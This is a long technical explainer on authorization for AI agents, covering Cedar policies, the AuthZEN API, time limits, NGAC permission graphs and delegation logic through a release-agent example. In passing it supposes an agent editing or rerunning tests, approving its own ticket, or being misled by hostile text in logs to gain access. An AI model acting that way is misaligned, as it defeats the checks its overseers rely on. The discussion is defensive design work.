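XACML, an older policy language, instead lets the policy writer choose how to resolve conflicts. Under a method that favours permits, Dana's grant would override the freeze. Hu and colleagues call a policy that settles conflicts between policies a metapolicy. Two departments that merge their policies need to agree on a metapolicy first, or the same pair of rules may give opposite results.

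Prohibitions get most of the attention, but permits can cause more trouble because they add up. If a colleague of Dana's writes a second policy that lets every agent in the release group deploy to production, the release agent no longer needs a ticket. Dana's conditions limit only her own permit. A requirement that should bind everyone has to be a prohibition:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"deploy",
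  resource == Service::"payments-production"
)
unless { context has ticket && context.ticket.status == "approved" };
```

With this in place, the colleague's policy may still drop the office hours, but it cannot get around the ticket.

### When an attribute is missing

Dana's policy checks whether a ticket exists before reading its status. Without that check, a request with no ticket would cause an error, and Cedar ignores a policy that produces an error. Cedar would still deny the request, because it denies requests by default and would have ignored the only policy that permits them.

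Ignoring a prohibition is dangerous. Suppose the manager had instead written the freeze as `when { context.freeze }`, with the value coming from a calendar service. If that service goes down and the value is missing, the policy produces an error, Cedar skips it, and Dana's permit lets the deployment through in the middle of the freeze. Cedar's documentation warns that an error can make a prohibition fail to block access. The safer form forbids deployment unless the value is present and false:

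`unless { context has freeze && context.freeze == false }`

Cedar skips any policy that produces an error and has no setting to deny the request instead, though a comment in its source code shows that its developers debated other modes. Cedar's reply lists the policies that failed, so an enforcement point can refuse any approval that comes with an error. That would be sensible for production, but one badly written policy could then halt every release. Checking the policies against a schema in advance finds many such faults, but Cedar does not require this.

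### Asking an outside decision point

The enforcement point in front of the deployment service needs a way to send these facts to the decision point. For years each product had its own format, which tied a company's enforcement points to one supplier. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale), from the OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN working group, defines a common format. The foundation's members have approved it as final, so its text will not change (OpenID Foundation, *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved*, 2026).

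The release agent's request on 9 March would look like this:

```
{
  "subject":  { "type": "agent", "id": "payments-release" },
  "action":   { "name": "deploy" },
  "resource": { "type": "service", "id": "payments-production" },
  "context":  { "now": "2027-03-09T11:00:00Z", "weekday": 2,
                "testsPassed": true,
                "ticket": { "id": "CHG-118", "status": "approved" } }
}
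```

The reply is `{ "decision": true }`. AuthZEN does not prescribe a policy language, so the company could replace Cedar without rewriting its enforcement points.

A refusal is a normal reply with the value `false`. If the decision point fails, the enforcement point instead gets an error code, which the specification keeps separate from any decision. The engineer building the enforcement point must make it block the deployment in that case. If it lets requests through after three failed attempts to keep releases moving, anyone who can crash the decision point can get an unapproved deployment into production.

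The reply can also give reasons, worded differently for administrators and users. An agent that receives a bare refusal may keep trying other hours and routes, whereas one that receives "no approved ticket" has reason to stop and ask for a ticket. Hu and colleagues also see a case for hiding rules, because a subject that knows them may manipulate its attributes to satisfy them. It seems reasonable to tell the agent what is missing when only somebody else can supply it.

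AuthZEN also has a search function that returns every subject allowed to perform an action on a resource. This helps answer the question about file X, but Gazitt and colleagues caution that a later request may get a different answer, for instance because the time has changed.

Whatever the format, the decision point has only the values the enforcement point sends. Gazitt and colleagues accept that it must trust those values, since the enforcement point has to carry out the decision anyway. Their reasoning holds for an enforcement point in front of the deployment service, but not if the program around the model fills that role, because the agent's own software would then supply the evidence for the agent's request.

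### Four kinds of time limit

People call a permission "temporary" when they may mean any of four things:

| Limit | Release example | What keeps track of it |
|---|---|---|
| Period of the grant | 1–31 March 2027 | The policy and a clock |
| Recurring window | Weekdays, 09:00–16:00 UTC | The policy, a clock and a calendar |
| Lifetime of a token | One hour from issue | The expiry time in the token |
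| Number of uses | One deployment per ticket | A counter outside the policy |

The grant expires when the period ends, and Dana has to make a new one. If only a window has closed, the grant remains and the agent can use it again the next morning.

Elisa Bertino, Piero Bonatti and Elena Ferrari worked out recurring windows for roles in 2001, in a model called temporal role-based access control. An administrator combines an overall period, a repeating pattern and an event, such as enabling a role. For the release agent, the statement would be roughly:

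*([1 March 2027, 31 March 2027], all.Weeks + {1, …, 5}.Days + 10.Hours ▷ 7.Hours, enable releaser)*

The pattern selects days one to five of every week, starts at the tenth hour of the day (09:00) and lasts seven hours. A companion statement disables the role at other times. The model also has triggers, which enable or disable one role when another changes. The company could use a trigger to enable an on-call engineer's role whenever releaser is enabled, so that someone can repair any damage when an agent deploys.

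This notation handles calendar conditions better than Cedar, which has no way to specify a Saturday. But it turns a role on or off for everyone who holds it, and it does not cover conditions such as test results or tickets. In practice a company would more likely keep the time window in the policy and have the enforcement point supply the calendar information. OASIS's *XACML v3.0 Time Extensions Version 1.0* (2020) defines an extension to XACML for time conditions.

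A token is a signed data object that carries a permission, and it can stay valid after the permitted window or the grant has ended. If the release agent gets a one-hour token at 15:50, and the deployment service checks only the token, the agent can start a deployment at 16:45. A one-hour token for reading logs issued at 23:40 on 31 March would outlast the grant by forty minutes. The issuer can prevent both by setting the token to expire when its normal lifetime, the current window or the grant ends, whichever comes first. Token expiry has other limits as a way to end access, which fall under revocation.

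A limit on the number of uses requires a record of past uses, but a Cedar policy keeps none and evaluates each request from the facts supplied with it. The enforcement point could send the number of deployments already made under a ticket, and the policy could require that number to be zero. But if two copies of the agent make requests at the same moment, both requests will carry a count of zero and both will succeed. The company also has to define a use. If a deployment starts and then fails, a limit on deployments started forces the agent to get a new ticket, while a limit on successful deployments lets it retry until one succeeds.

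### A deployment that starts at 15:59

Dana's policy tests the time of the request. It approves a deployment requested at 15:59, which ends at 16:39 if the work takes forty minutes. Whether this breaks the rule depends on the rule's purpose. The late finish is fine if she only wants to keep the agent from starting new work in the evening. But if she wants engineers at their desks when the faults in a bad release appear, even a deployment that finishes at 15:59 is too late.

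Hu and colleagues warn that policies in ordinary language can be ambiguous and hard to turn into rules a machine can enforce. For example, "from 09:00 to 16:00" could limit when a deployment starts or when it must finish. Checking the permission again at 16:00 and stopping a deployment in progress would leave the release half installed, so it is better to set an earlier cutoff for starting. If the deployment takes forty minutes and watching the results takes another twenty, the policy should refuse new deployments from 15:00.

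The deployment window can also block a repair. At 16:10 the new version starts to lose payments, and the agent requests permission to restore the previous one. Restoring it is also a deployment, so the decision point denies the request. Dana should have granted the agent a separate permission to undo its own releases at any hour, but only by restoring the version that ran just before. This permission carries some risk, since the previous version may contain the security hole that the release was meant to close.

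### A ticket withdrawn after the check

At 11:00:00 the decision point approves a deployment. Five seconds later Ben notices a mistake and withdraws his approval, but at 11:00:20 the deployment service starts work. Each component worked correctly, yet the company has released a version that nobody approves of. Programmers call the gap between the check and the action "time of check to time of use".

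Stored attributes widen the gap, because systems keep copies to avoid a network request for each decision and, as Hu and colleagues point out, a change has no effect until the next refresh. In their example, a ship with a poor connection may manage with a local copy of its crew's attributes because the crew hardly changes during a voyage, but a ticket can change in seconds. If the enforcement point refreshes its ticket data every five minutes and an approved deployment can wait ten minutes in a queue, the service may act on an approval that Ben withdrew almost fifteen minutes earlier. AuthZEN has no standard field for how long an approval remains valid, so the two sides would have to agree on one.

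The deployment service can check the ticket again just before it changes anything, which shrinks the gap to a fraction of a second. To close the gap, the service has to claim the ticket, which means that the ticket system, in one indivisible step, checks that the status is still "approved" and changes it to "in progress". If Ben's withdrawal arrives first, the claim fails and the deployment does not start. If the claim arrives first, Ben sees that the deployment has begun and knows he must stop it by other means. The same step enforces the limit of one deployment per ticket, because a second copy of the agent cannot claim a ticket that is already in progress.

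### An attribute the agent can write

A condition is worthless if the agent can make it true. Hu and colleagues require that a subject be unable to change an object's attributes to influence the decision, and that environment values be tamper-proof. For the production rule, that means asking of each attribute where it comes from:

| Attribute | Proper source | How the agent might influence it |
|---|---|---|
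| Time and weekday | A clock the company controls | By sending its own time with the request |
| Test result | The test system | By editing the tests or rerunning them |
| Ticket status | The ticket system | By approving the ticket itself |
| Version to deploy | The file the service receives | By getting one version approved and sending another |

In Bedrock AgentCore, AWS supplies the current time when a policy is evaluated, so the agent does not have to. But a policy can also test the parameters of a tool call, which come from the model. This is sound when the parameter determines the action. For example, if a policy limits refunds to 100 dollars and the tool pays out the amount in the call, the limit holds whatever amount the model supplies. A parameter such as `testsPassed` only reports a fact, so the enforcement point should ignore it and get the result from the test system.

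The policy above also needs to check the version, because it accepts any approved ticket, including one for last week's release. The ticket and the test result should both contain a hash of the version, and the deployment service should compare both hashes with the hash of the file it is about to install.

Even a test result from the proper source may be misleading, because some tests occasionally pass when they should fail. Suppose a faulty version has a 20 percent chance of passing on each run, and the agent may rerun the tests as often as it likes. After five independent runs, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. This can happen without bad intent, since rerunning a failed test is ordinary practice. The company could require a pass on the first run or on a majority of runs, and should keep the agent from editing the tests that decide its own access.

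### "Only if needed"

Suppose Dana adds that the agent may read the logs "only if needed". Hu and colleagues mention need-to-know among the factors in ordinary-language policies, but no system records whether an agent needs a file. A programmer could add `context.needed` to the policy, and Cedar would evaluate it, but whoever sets the value would then make the decision. If the agent sets it, Dana's access rule works only as an instruction to the agent. If a second model sets it, the value is that model's opinion, which hostile text in the request may sway.

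The usual solution is to substitute a condition that a machine can check. The policy might allow the agent to read the last 24 hours of logs while the payments service has an open fault report. The agent can then read logs it has no use for while a report is open, and it can't investigate a problem that nobody has reported yet. Dana must decide which error she minds more. If neither is acceptable, a person has to approve each case, which takes up that person's attention.

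### Permissions for one task

Dana's grant is a standing permission because it exists whether or not there is anything to release. The alternative is to grant a permission when a task begins and end it when the task is done. NIST's *Back to the Future* says that short-lived agents are common, but that not everyone realises their credentials and authorizations should be just as short-lived. It adds that giving access only when it is needed is not yet universal practice.

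Dana set no conditions on staging, so the agent can deploy there for all 744 hours of March. If it rehearses ten releases and each takes an hour, it doesn't need the permission for the other 734 hours. During that time, a thief could use the permission for something else, or hostile text in a log file could trick the agent into doing so. Permissions for single tasks would reduce the exposure to about ten hours.

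For production, the gain from per-task permissions is smaller than it looks. The window is open for 161 hours in March, seven on each of 23 weekdays, but the permission can't be used without an approved ticket. If the ticket names one version and the deployment service can claim it only once, Dana's standing grant already works much like a grant for one task. Per-task permissions are safer because they are tied to a specific piece of work, and a condition can tie a permission to that work as well as a new grant can.

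Per-task permissions also shift risk to the process of issuing them. The service that issues them needs standing authority to grant any of them, which makes it a highly valuable target for attackers. Someone must also describe the task. If the agent does this itself, an attacker who has misled it can make it submit a valid request for the wrong permissions. An agent may also discover halfway through a task that it needs something nobody foresaw, such as a configuration file, and have to wait for another grant. To avoid this delay, people may start making the initial grants too broad.

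NIST bases its case for short-lived access on a long record of incidents with stolen long-lived tokens. That record is good evidence against credentials that never expire, but NIST does not compare per-task grants with standing grants that have strict conditions. Dana's company could sensibly tie permission for each production deployment to one ticket and one version, and issue staging access for each rehearsal if this can be automated. Permission to read logs can remain standing if the logs contain no customer data. Otherwise, it belongs with the permissions granted per task.

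## Next Generation Access Control: permissions as a graph

Issuing a permission for each task means changing the policy many times a day, and a Cedar policy does not specify who may make those changes. Next Generation Access Control (NGAC) represents permissions and the right to change them in a single graph. The same check determines whether an agent may deploy a service and whether someone may give the agent that right.

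NGAC grew out of the Policy Machine, a project NIST began in 2003. According to *A Comparison of Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Standards* (Ferraiolo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2016, NIST Special Publication 800-178), organisations had specified many kinds of access policy, but off-the-shelf products could enforce only a few of them, and any single product could enforce even fewer. NIST wanted one mechanism that an administrator could configure for all of them. INCITS, a US standards committee, published the first part of the resulting standard in 2013. Booth and colleagues consider NGAC suitable for agents because it supports event-driven policy updates, delegation and least privilege.

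### Nodes and relations

NGAC calls the subject a user and the resource an object. Users belong to containers called user attributes, and objects to containers called object attributes. Where a Cedar policy might test `service = payments`, an NGAC graph represents the same condition as membership in a container for payments services. Containers can hold other containers. Policy classes are at the top, and each one groups the containers for one policy, such as the rules about teams.

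Four relations connect these elements:

| Relation | Meaning | Release example |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | An element belongs to a container | The release agent belongs to Payments Agents |
| Association | Members of a user attribute hold certain rights over the contents of another attribute | Payments Agents may deploy Payments Services |
| Prohibition | A user, a user attribute's members or a process may not use certain rights | The release agent may not write to change tickets |
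| Obligation | When a given event happens, the system changes the graph in a given way | Once an instance has read customer records, it may no longer deploy |

A prohibition overrides any association. Ferraiolo and colleagues give the example of a tax auditor who may edit every tax return except his own.

A process in NGAC is a running program, here one instance of the agent. It has the same attributes as the user it works for, but a prohibition can apply to it alone. The system could therefore stop one of the hundred overnight copies without stopping the others. However, only an obligation can create a prohibition on a process, so Dana cannot add one by hand when she notices a copy misbehaving. Somebody must have defined the misbehaviour in advance as an event that triggers the obligation.

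### The rule for a privilege

A privilege is a triple (*u*, *ar*, *e*), meaning that user *u* holds access right *ar* over element *e*. No administrator writes privileges down, because the system derives them from assignments and associations. Under the rule in Ferraiolo and colleagues, (*u*, *ar*, *e*) is a privilege if and only if, for every policy class *pc* that contains *e*, there is an association between a user attribute *ua* and an attribute *at*, with a set of rights *ars*, such that:

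1. *ua* contains *u*;
2. *at* contains *e*;
3. *pc* contains *at*;
4. *ars* includes *ar*.

Containment can be indirect, through several assignments. Each policy class needs at least one association that satisfies it, but different associations can satisfy different classes. If an object belonged to no policy class, the rule would hold trivially and everyone would have every right over the object, which is a good reason for NGAC's requirement that every object belong to at least one class.

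The decision point determines which rights a request requires. It grants the request only if the user has a privilege for each right and no prohibition applies to the user or the process.

### Two requests by the release agent

Suppose the company has a policy class for team membership and another for the environment. It also runs a ledger service, which belongs to a different team. Leaving aside the office hours, the tests and the ticket for now, the graph could look like this, with `r` standing for the right to read:

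```
Assignments of users and objects
  release-agent        → Payments Agents, Staging Deployers,
                         Production Deployers
  payments-staging     → Payments Services, Staging
  payments-production  → Payments Services, Production
  ledger-production    → Ledger Services, Production
  payments.log         → Payments Logs

Assignments to policy classes
  Payments Agents, Payments Services,
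  Payments Logs, Ledger Services          → TEAM
  Staging Deployers, Production Deployers,
  Staging, Production                     → ENVIRONMENT

Associations
  Payments Agents      --{deploy}--  Payments Services
  Payments Agents      --{r}--       Payments Logs
  Staging Deployers    --{deploy}--  Staging
  Production Deployers --{deploy}--  Production
```

The agent first asks to deploy `payments-production`. The object belongs to Payments Services, which is in TEAM, and to Production, which is in ENVIRONMENT, so an association must meet the four conditions for each class. For TEAM, the association between Payments Agents and Payments Services meets them because the agent is in the first container, the object is in the second, the second is in TEAM, and the rights include `deploy`. For ENVIRONMENT, the association between Production Deployers and Production also meets all four. The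 agent therefore has the privilege, and since no prohibition applies, the decision point grants the request.

The agent then asks to deploy `ledger-production`. This object is also in Production, so the same association satisfies ENVIRONMENT. But in TEAM it belongs to Ledger Services, and no association gives the agent rights over that container. Both classes must be satisfied, so the agent has no privilege and the decision point refuses the request.

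Some descriptions of NGAC leave out the requirement to satisfy every class. *Text2NGAC* (2026), which presents a tool that builds NGAC graphs from written policies, describes access as a path from user to resource that no prohibition blocks. A path runs from the release agent through Production Deployers and Production to the ledger, which is another team's service, so software that followed this rule would let the agent deploy it.

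Access must be allowed under every policy class that contains the resource, which limits the harm from a broad permission. In Cedar, such a permission could bypass the ticket requirement. In this graph, if a colleague gave every agent the right to deploy to Production, the agents still couldn't deploy to anything TEAM protects unless TEAM also allowed it. Within one class, though, associations add up just as permits do. Anyone who could remove `payments-production` from TEAM would also remove the requirement for TEAM's permission, so the right to delete an assignment may matter more than the right to create an association.

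Associations should also lead to containers rather than to single objects. Read literally, the rule lets an association with an object satisfy every class the object belongs to, but in one example Ferraiolo and colleagues treat such an association as satisfying only one class. Using a container that belongs to a single class avoids this ambiguity.

### Who may change the graph

In NGAC, associations also grant the right to change the graph, with administrative rights in place of `deploy` or `r`. To create an association, a user needs `create-assoc-from` over the user attribute at one end and `create-assoc-to` over the attribute at the other. The user also needs a right to hand out each access right in the association, such as `r-allocate` for reading.

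Dana wants the release agent to be able to let the diagnostic agent read logs. She or an administrator puts the release agent in a container called Log Sharers and the diagnostic agent in one called Diagnostics, then adds two associations:

```
Log Sharers --{create-assoc-from, delete-assoc-from}-- Diagnostics
Log Sharers --{create-assoc-to, delete-assoc-to, r-allocate}-- Payments Logs
```

The release agent can now delegate by creating `Diagnostics --{r}-- Payments Logs`. It can't pass on the right to deploy, because it has no right to allocate `deploy`. It can't give log access to any other agent either, because it can only create associations that start from Diagnostics. The diagnostic agent has no administrative rights, so it can't delegate further. To revoke the access, the release agent deletes the association, and the diagnostic agent's next request to read a log fails.

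The same principle applies at every level of administration. A new system starts with an empty graph and one superuser, who creates administrators with limited rights, and they in turn create others. An organisation can also prohibit administrative acts, for example by letting an administrator manage everyone's access to payroll except her own. Ferraiolo and colleagues say XACML, the older policy language, cannot naturally express this.

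An association records two attributes and a set of rights, but not who created it or when it ends. If Dana removes the release agent from Payments Agents, the release agent can no longer read the logs, but the diagnostic agent still can. Changes to the graph also count as events, so an obligation can fix this by deleting the second association whenever somebody deletes the release agent's assignment. Someone has to write that obligation when setting up the delegation. The company has to record the grantor and end date of Dana's grant elsewhere, for example in its register.

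### Withdrawing access after an event

Suppose some of the payments logs contain customer records, and the company puts those in a container called Customer Records. An instance of the release agent that has read them should not be able to copy them anywhere else. The company adds an obligation:

```
when  any process p performs r on an object in Customer Records
do    create p_deny(p, {deploy, w}, ¬Customer Records)
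```

The sign ¬ means everything outside the container, and `w` is the right to write. Once an instance has read a customer record, it can no longer deploy or write anywhere outside Customer Records, but other instances keep their rights.

Ferraiolo and colleagues describe obligations of this kind as a defence against malicious programs. If Alice may read a secret file and write to a shared one, a program running under her name can copy the first into the second without her knowledge. Barring others from the secret file does not help, because they can read the copy. Hostile text in a log could lead an agent to leak the file in the same way, and the obligation would block the leak whatever the agent tried.

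The system applies an obligation only after the event has succeeded, so the first read always goes through. To close this gap, the enforcement point should hold back the file's contents until the prohibition is in place. The protection also covers only channels that pass through an enforcement point. If the agent keeps notes in a database that its other copies read, that database has to be an object in the graph, or the records can travel through it. A model rented over the internet is harder to handle, because sending it a log writes data outside the container. The company must either exempt those calls or accept that the agent stops working as soon as it reads a customer record.

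Obligations can also grant access. The company could place `payments-production` in a third policy class, CHANGE, which only members of a container called Cleared can satisfy. When Ben approves a ticket, an obligation assigns the release agent to Cleared, and another removes it after the agent has deployed. This comes close to the condition in Dana's grant, but the deployment service still has to claim the ticket, because two copies could get through before the second obligation runs. Ben's approval also has to pass through NGAC, because NGAC does not detect events in a separate ticket program.

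### "What can this agent reach?"

Ferraiolo and colleagues compare working out who has access under a set of logical rules to the satisfiability problem, which has no known method that is fast in all cases. In an NGAC graph, a program can work out access by following the relations. Starting from the release agent, it finds three user attributes and four associations, which lead to both copies of the payments service, the log and the ledger. It then checks each of these objects against that object's policy classes and excludes the ledger. The agent can therefore deploy the payments service to staging and production and read the log.

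The comparison makes rules look worse than they often are. Dana's Cedar policy names one agent and one service, so anyone can see whom it admits. This becomes harder when many rules test many attributes. Ferraiolo is also in the working group for the NGAC standard, as the publication discloses.

A review of the current graph doesn't show what the agent could reach tomorrow. Saltzer and Schroeder's question about O'Hara also covered who could give him access, and in NGAC that depends on every change any user or obligation might make. Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model*, call a system safe if no sequence of permitted changes can create new access. They prove that deciding whether a system is safe is coNP-complete under mild assumptions, such as limiting each command to one change. A single sequence that creates new access proves a system unsafe, but no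 known method can always confirm quickly that a system is safe.

With 40 possible relations, Tan and colleagues' own algorithm considers at most 1.45⁴⁰ sets of compatible relations, about 2.8 million, while a naive search considers 2⁴⁰ sets, about 1.1 trillion. But the algorithm performs close to its worst when a graph contains groups of attributes that no user may combine, such as the preparer and the authorizer of pay cheques. The release needs such a restriction so that no user can be both releaser and approver. They also leave policy classes out of their formal model. A graph with a single class behaves like that model, so the problem is no easier in full NGAC, though the algorithm would need changes to handle several classes.

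### Time and context

Ferraiolo and colleagues acknowledge that NGAC, unlike XACML, does not directly support conditions on the environment, such as the time or a threat level. Tetrate, a software company that promotes NGAC, claims that NGAC can allow or refuse access according to time and location. Both statements can be true if a product checks these conditions outside the graph or edits the graph as they change.

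To enforce Dana's office hours by editing the graph, the company could run a scheduler that assigns the release agent to a container at 09:00 and removes it at 16:00 on each of the 23 weekdays in March. That takes 46 changes to the graph, whereas a Cedar policy needs two comparisons. If the scheduler crashed at 15:50, the agent could deploy all night, but the Cedar policy stops permitting deployments at 16:00 as long as it receives the right time. The office hours also need their own policy class, because if the scheduler and the ticket obligation both used Cleared, Ben's approval of a ticket at 20:00 would give the agent access to production immediately. For conditions like these, it is simpler to have the enforcement point check the time before it consults the graph.

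NGAC is also wordier when a rule compares two attributes. "An agent may deploy only the service in its register entry" is one rule in Cedar, however many services the company runs. In NGAC, each service needs its own user attribute and association. Ferraiolo and colleagues report the same effect with hospital wards, where three XACML rules cover any number of wards but NGAC needs more associations for each additional ward. NGAC containers also cannot represent arithmetic conditions, such as a purchase staying within a credit limit.

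### Speed

NIST's reference implementation computes a decision in time proportional to *m* + *n*, where *m* is the number of relations and *n* the number of nodes in the part of the graph relevant to the user. Ten thousand unconnected agents would therefore not slow the decision on the release agent's request. *Linear Time Algorithms to Restrict Insider Access using Multi-Policy Access Control Systems* (Mell, Shook and colleagues, 2017) describes methods of this kind. Ferraiolo and colleagues contrast these methods with XACML products, in which loading policies from disk becomes notably slow with more than 100 policies.

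These results show how the work grows but not how long a decision takes, and Ferraiolo and colleagues give no timings for NGAC. Their evidence about XACML comes from tests published in 2008 and 2015 and does not cover Cedar. Other tasks may also scale less well than single decisions. *Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* (2025) reports that the work of detecting privilege problems in a standard NGAC graph grows with the square of the graph's size, though the paper promotes a different structure. *Towards efficient implementation of attribute-based access control* criticises earlier NGAC systems for preparatory calculations that grow rapidly with the number of users, objects and policies. Such preparation would be especially burdensome with agents, because every short-lived agent or per-task grant changes the graph.

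### Adoption

Ferraiolo and colleagues knew of at least one commercial deployment of NGAC in 2016, possibly the first. Medidata, which provides software for clinical research, was using its own version of the Policy Machine to protect data in several clinical trials and planned to extend it to its other products. Ferraiolo and colleagues also noted that customers had few NGAC products to test. This evidence is ten years old, so it is weak evidence of current use. NIST's open-source Policy Machine is available as a Java library, but its stated goal is to demonstrate NGAC.

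XACML had a ten-year head start on NGAC. Its first version came out in 2003, and there were many XACML products by the time the first part of NGAC appeared. The NGAC standard was also hard to work with, because its three documents repeated and contradicted one another. INCITS's *Next Generation Access Control (NGAC)* (2020) replaced them with one document for that reason. A standards shop listed the 2020 text at €92 before tax, while Cedar's documentation is free to read. The standard defines correct behaviour in set theory but doesn't specify how to implement it. This allows competing products, but each supplier has to work out its own algorithms.

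Moving to NGAC is probably the largest obstacle. Dana's company would have to enter its agents, services and logs in one graph and keep it up to date, even if it already has good rules elsewhere. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LMMs* (2026) describes turning written policies into a graph by hand as slow work for experts, in which a single error can allow unintended access. It instead has a language model fill in a template, from which a conventional program builds the graph. It also notes that the five tests in *Text2NGAC* check only how a graph is built. A graph could therefore pass all five and still let the release agent deploy the ledger, so somebody has to try such requests and compare the answers with what the company meant.

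## What delegation passes on, and what it must not

An NGAC graph can let the release agent give the diagnostic agent access to the payments logs, but the new association does not record that this access came from Dana through the release agent. Delegation in the strict sense keeps that record. It gives another party authority to act on one's behalf while both remain identifiable. People also call looser arrangements delegation, but these behave differently when something goes wrong.

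### Delegation and its neighbours

Under impersonation, the agent acts under Dana's identity, for example by logging in with her password, and the deployment service cannot tell the two apart. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) calls such credential sharing the most pressing security threat to agent systems today. It includes reports from its contributors that private equity firms have let assistants log in to email and document systems as one of the partners, and that insurers have agents deciding claims while logged in as human adjusters. It gives no figures, so these reports show that the practice has reached regulated industries but not how common it is.

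If an administrator assigns the agent the role of releaser, the agent's permission has no link to Dana. Dana can instead transfer her own right to the agent, but then she no longer has it. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), classical models of delegation distinguish transfers from grants that leave the giver's right intact. A transfer suits work that only one party should do at a time. If Dana transfers her right to deploy for an afternoon, she and the agent can't start two releases at once, but she also can't step in if the agent fails.

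| Arrangement | Whom the log names | Does Dana keep her right? | If the company ends Dana's right to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Dana | Yes | The agent loses it too |
| Role assignment | The agent | Yes | The agent keeps its own |
| Transfer | The agent | No | The agent has it until someone takes it back |
| Delegation | The agent, on behalf of Dana | Yes | The agent should lose it too |

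*Authorization Architectures* also distinguishes explicit delegation, which produces a token, a policy decision or some other record, from implicit delegation, where a system infers authority from an instruction. If Dana types "get the fix out today", she has told the agent what she wants, but if the system infers a new permission from her sentence, it allows a model to grant itself authority.

### "Speaks for" and "on behalf of"

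*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) presents a logic for stating such relationships precisely. Its basic relation is *A* "speaks for" *B*, written *A* ⇒ *B*, which means that a statement by *A* is reason enough to believe that *B* makes the same statement. The release agent's key speaks for the release agent, so the deployment service treats a request signed with that key as the agent's. A principal can also let another principal speak for it. If Dana says that the agent speaks for her, that statement is enough to establish in the logic that it does.

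Such a handover would give the agent too much authority, because every request it made would count as Dana's. Lampson and colleagues mention a weaker relation that covers only some statements, such as requests to read. They also define a compound principal, *R for D*, which here means the release agent (*R*) acting on behalf of Dana (*D*). An access list can give *R for D* different rights from those of either Dana or the agent.

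The agent can always claim to act for Dana. The logic writes the bare claim as *R|D*, or "*R* quoting *D*", and *R* may be mistaken or lying. It takes a delegation to turn the quotation into *R for D*:

```
K = the release agent's key

1. D says (R|D ⇒ R for D)       Dana delegates
2. R|D says (R|D ⇒ R for D)     the agent accepts
3. R|D ⇒ R for D                follows from 1 and 2
4. K says D says "deploy"       the request on 9 March
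5. R|D says "deploy"            because K speaks for R
6. R for D says "deploy"        from 3 and 5
```

If the access list for production contains *R for D*, the deployment service obeys line 6. Without Dana's delegation, the agent could get only as far as line 5, which that entry does not cover. Line 2 is necessary because both parties contribute to a request from *R for D*, so both must consent. Dana's statement expires after a short time, perhaps 30 minutes, and the agent must ask for a new one before then. *Authentication in the Taos Operating System* (Wobber, Abadi and colleagues) describes an implementation of this approach that is efficient enough for a substantial community of users.

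In 1993, Abadi, Burrows and colleagues gave a fuller treatment that includes chains in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*. If the diagnostic agent *G* acts for the release agent, which acts for Dana, the request comes from *G for (R for D)*. In their practical algorithm, an entry in an access list matches only a chain of the same length, so an entry for *R for D* does not admit the diagnostic agent. The owner of the logs has to list the longer chain or mark a link as repeatable. They chose restrictions like this because deciding requests in a more general version of the calculus takes exponential time.

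The logic establishes who is asking on whose behalf, but not what that pair may do. Abadi and colleagues conclude that the meaning of delegation depends on what people write in access lists and how the parties behave, which makes it a matter of policy. If Dana wants to delegate only some of her authority, she first adopts a weaker role, and the agent acts for "Dana as releaser". This limits the agent only if the access lists give that role fewer rights than they give Dana. Howell and Kotz later extended the logic to restricted delegation in *An Access-Control Calculus for Spanning Administrative Domains*.

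### The case for an intersection

A common policy for such pairs is to allow only what every party could do. Let *A* be the agent's own permissions, *U* those of the user it acts for, and *T* those the task needs. The agent's effective authority *E* is then:

*E = A ∩ U ∩ T*

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to whole chains by limiting an agent to the intersection of the authority along the chain. The argument for the formula has four premises:

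1. The company approved the agent for certain work only, so *E* lies within *A*.
2. The agent's authority for this request comes from the user, and nobody can give what they do not have, so *E* lies within *U*.
3. The user gave that authority for one task, and least privilege rules out the rest, so *E* lies within *T*.
4. Nothing else stands in the way of a request that passes all three tests, so *E* includes everything in the intersection.

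Suppose Dana may deploy both the payments service and the ledger, and she asks the release agent to rehearse Tuesday's release in staging:

| Permission | Agent | Dana | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy payments to staging | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| Read payments logs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| Deploy payments to production | Yes | Yes | No | Deny |
| Deploy the ledger to staging | No | Yes | No | Deny |

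Premise 4 is false as stated, because a production release also needs a ticket and must happen at a permitted hour. This is a minor problem for the argument, since the intersection can serve as an upper limit that other rules reduce. Premise 3 does not settle who works out *T*. In some designs a model selects the scope, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out, so hostile text could widen it. Premise 2 has the most serious problem, because an agent's authority does not always come from its user.

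### When the agent must read what its user may not

Abadi and colleagues described a counterexample to the formula in 1993. A user may run certain files but not read them. A machine working for the user must read the files to run them, and the file server allows this because the machine is trusted not to show them to the user. Reading falls within *A* and *T* but outside *U*, so the intersection would exclude it and the user could not run the files.

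Dana's company has a similar case if a release needs the production database password, which Dana isn't allowed to see. The company can still follow the formula by having the deployment service read the password. The agent then requests only a deployment, which Dana is allowed to make, and never receives the password. The exception still exists, but it now applies to a fixed program that uses the password for one purpose.

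Protecting a secret is harder when the agent itself must interpret it. Suppose the agent has to tell Dana whether a release conflicts with confidential fraud rules. The company could list *R for D* as a reader of the rules, even though Dana alone is not one. The trusted machine's extra right was justified because the machine could guarantee something that its user could not. A language model is poorly suited to guarantee secrecy, since Dana or a line in the release notes may cause it to quote the rules. A fixed program that passes on only "conflict" or "no conflict" gives better protection. Each answer still leaks a little, and 20 well-chosen checks can distinguish about a million cases (2²⁰).

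### Several users, or none

When an agent reads data to answer a question, *U* has to be the intersection of the permissions of everyone who will see the reply. Suppose the release agent answers questions in a chat channel shared by Dana, Ben and a contractor who may not see customer records. If the agent used everyone's combined permissions, the contractor could get the records by asking why a payment failed. If it used only the asker's permissions, he would still see them when Dana asked the same question. With the intersection, one newcomer with few rights would make the agent nearly useless to the whole channel, so it should answer Dana privately. It must also keep that answer out of any notes it uses when it next answers the contractor.

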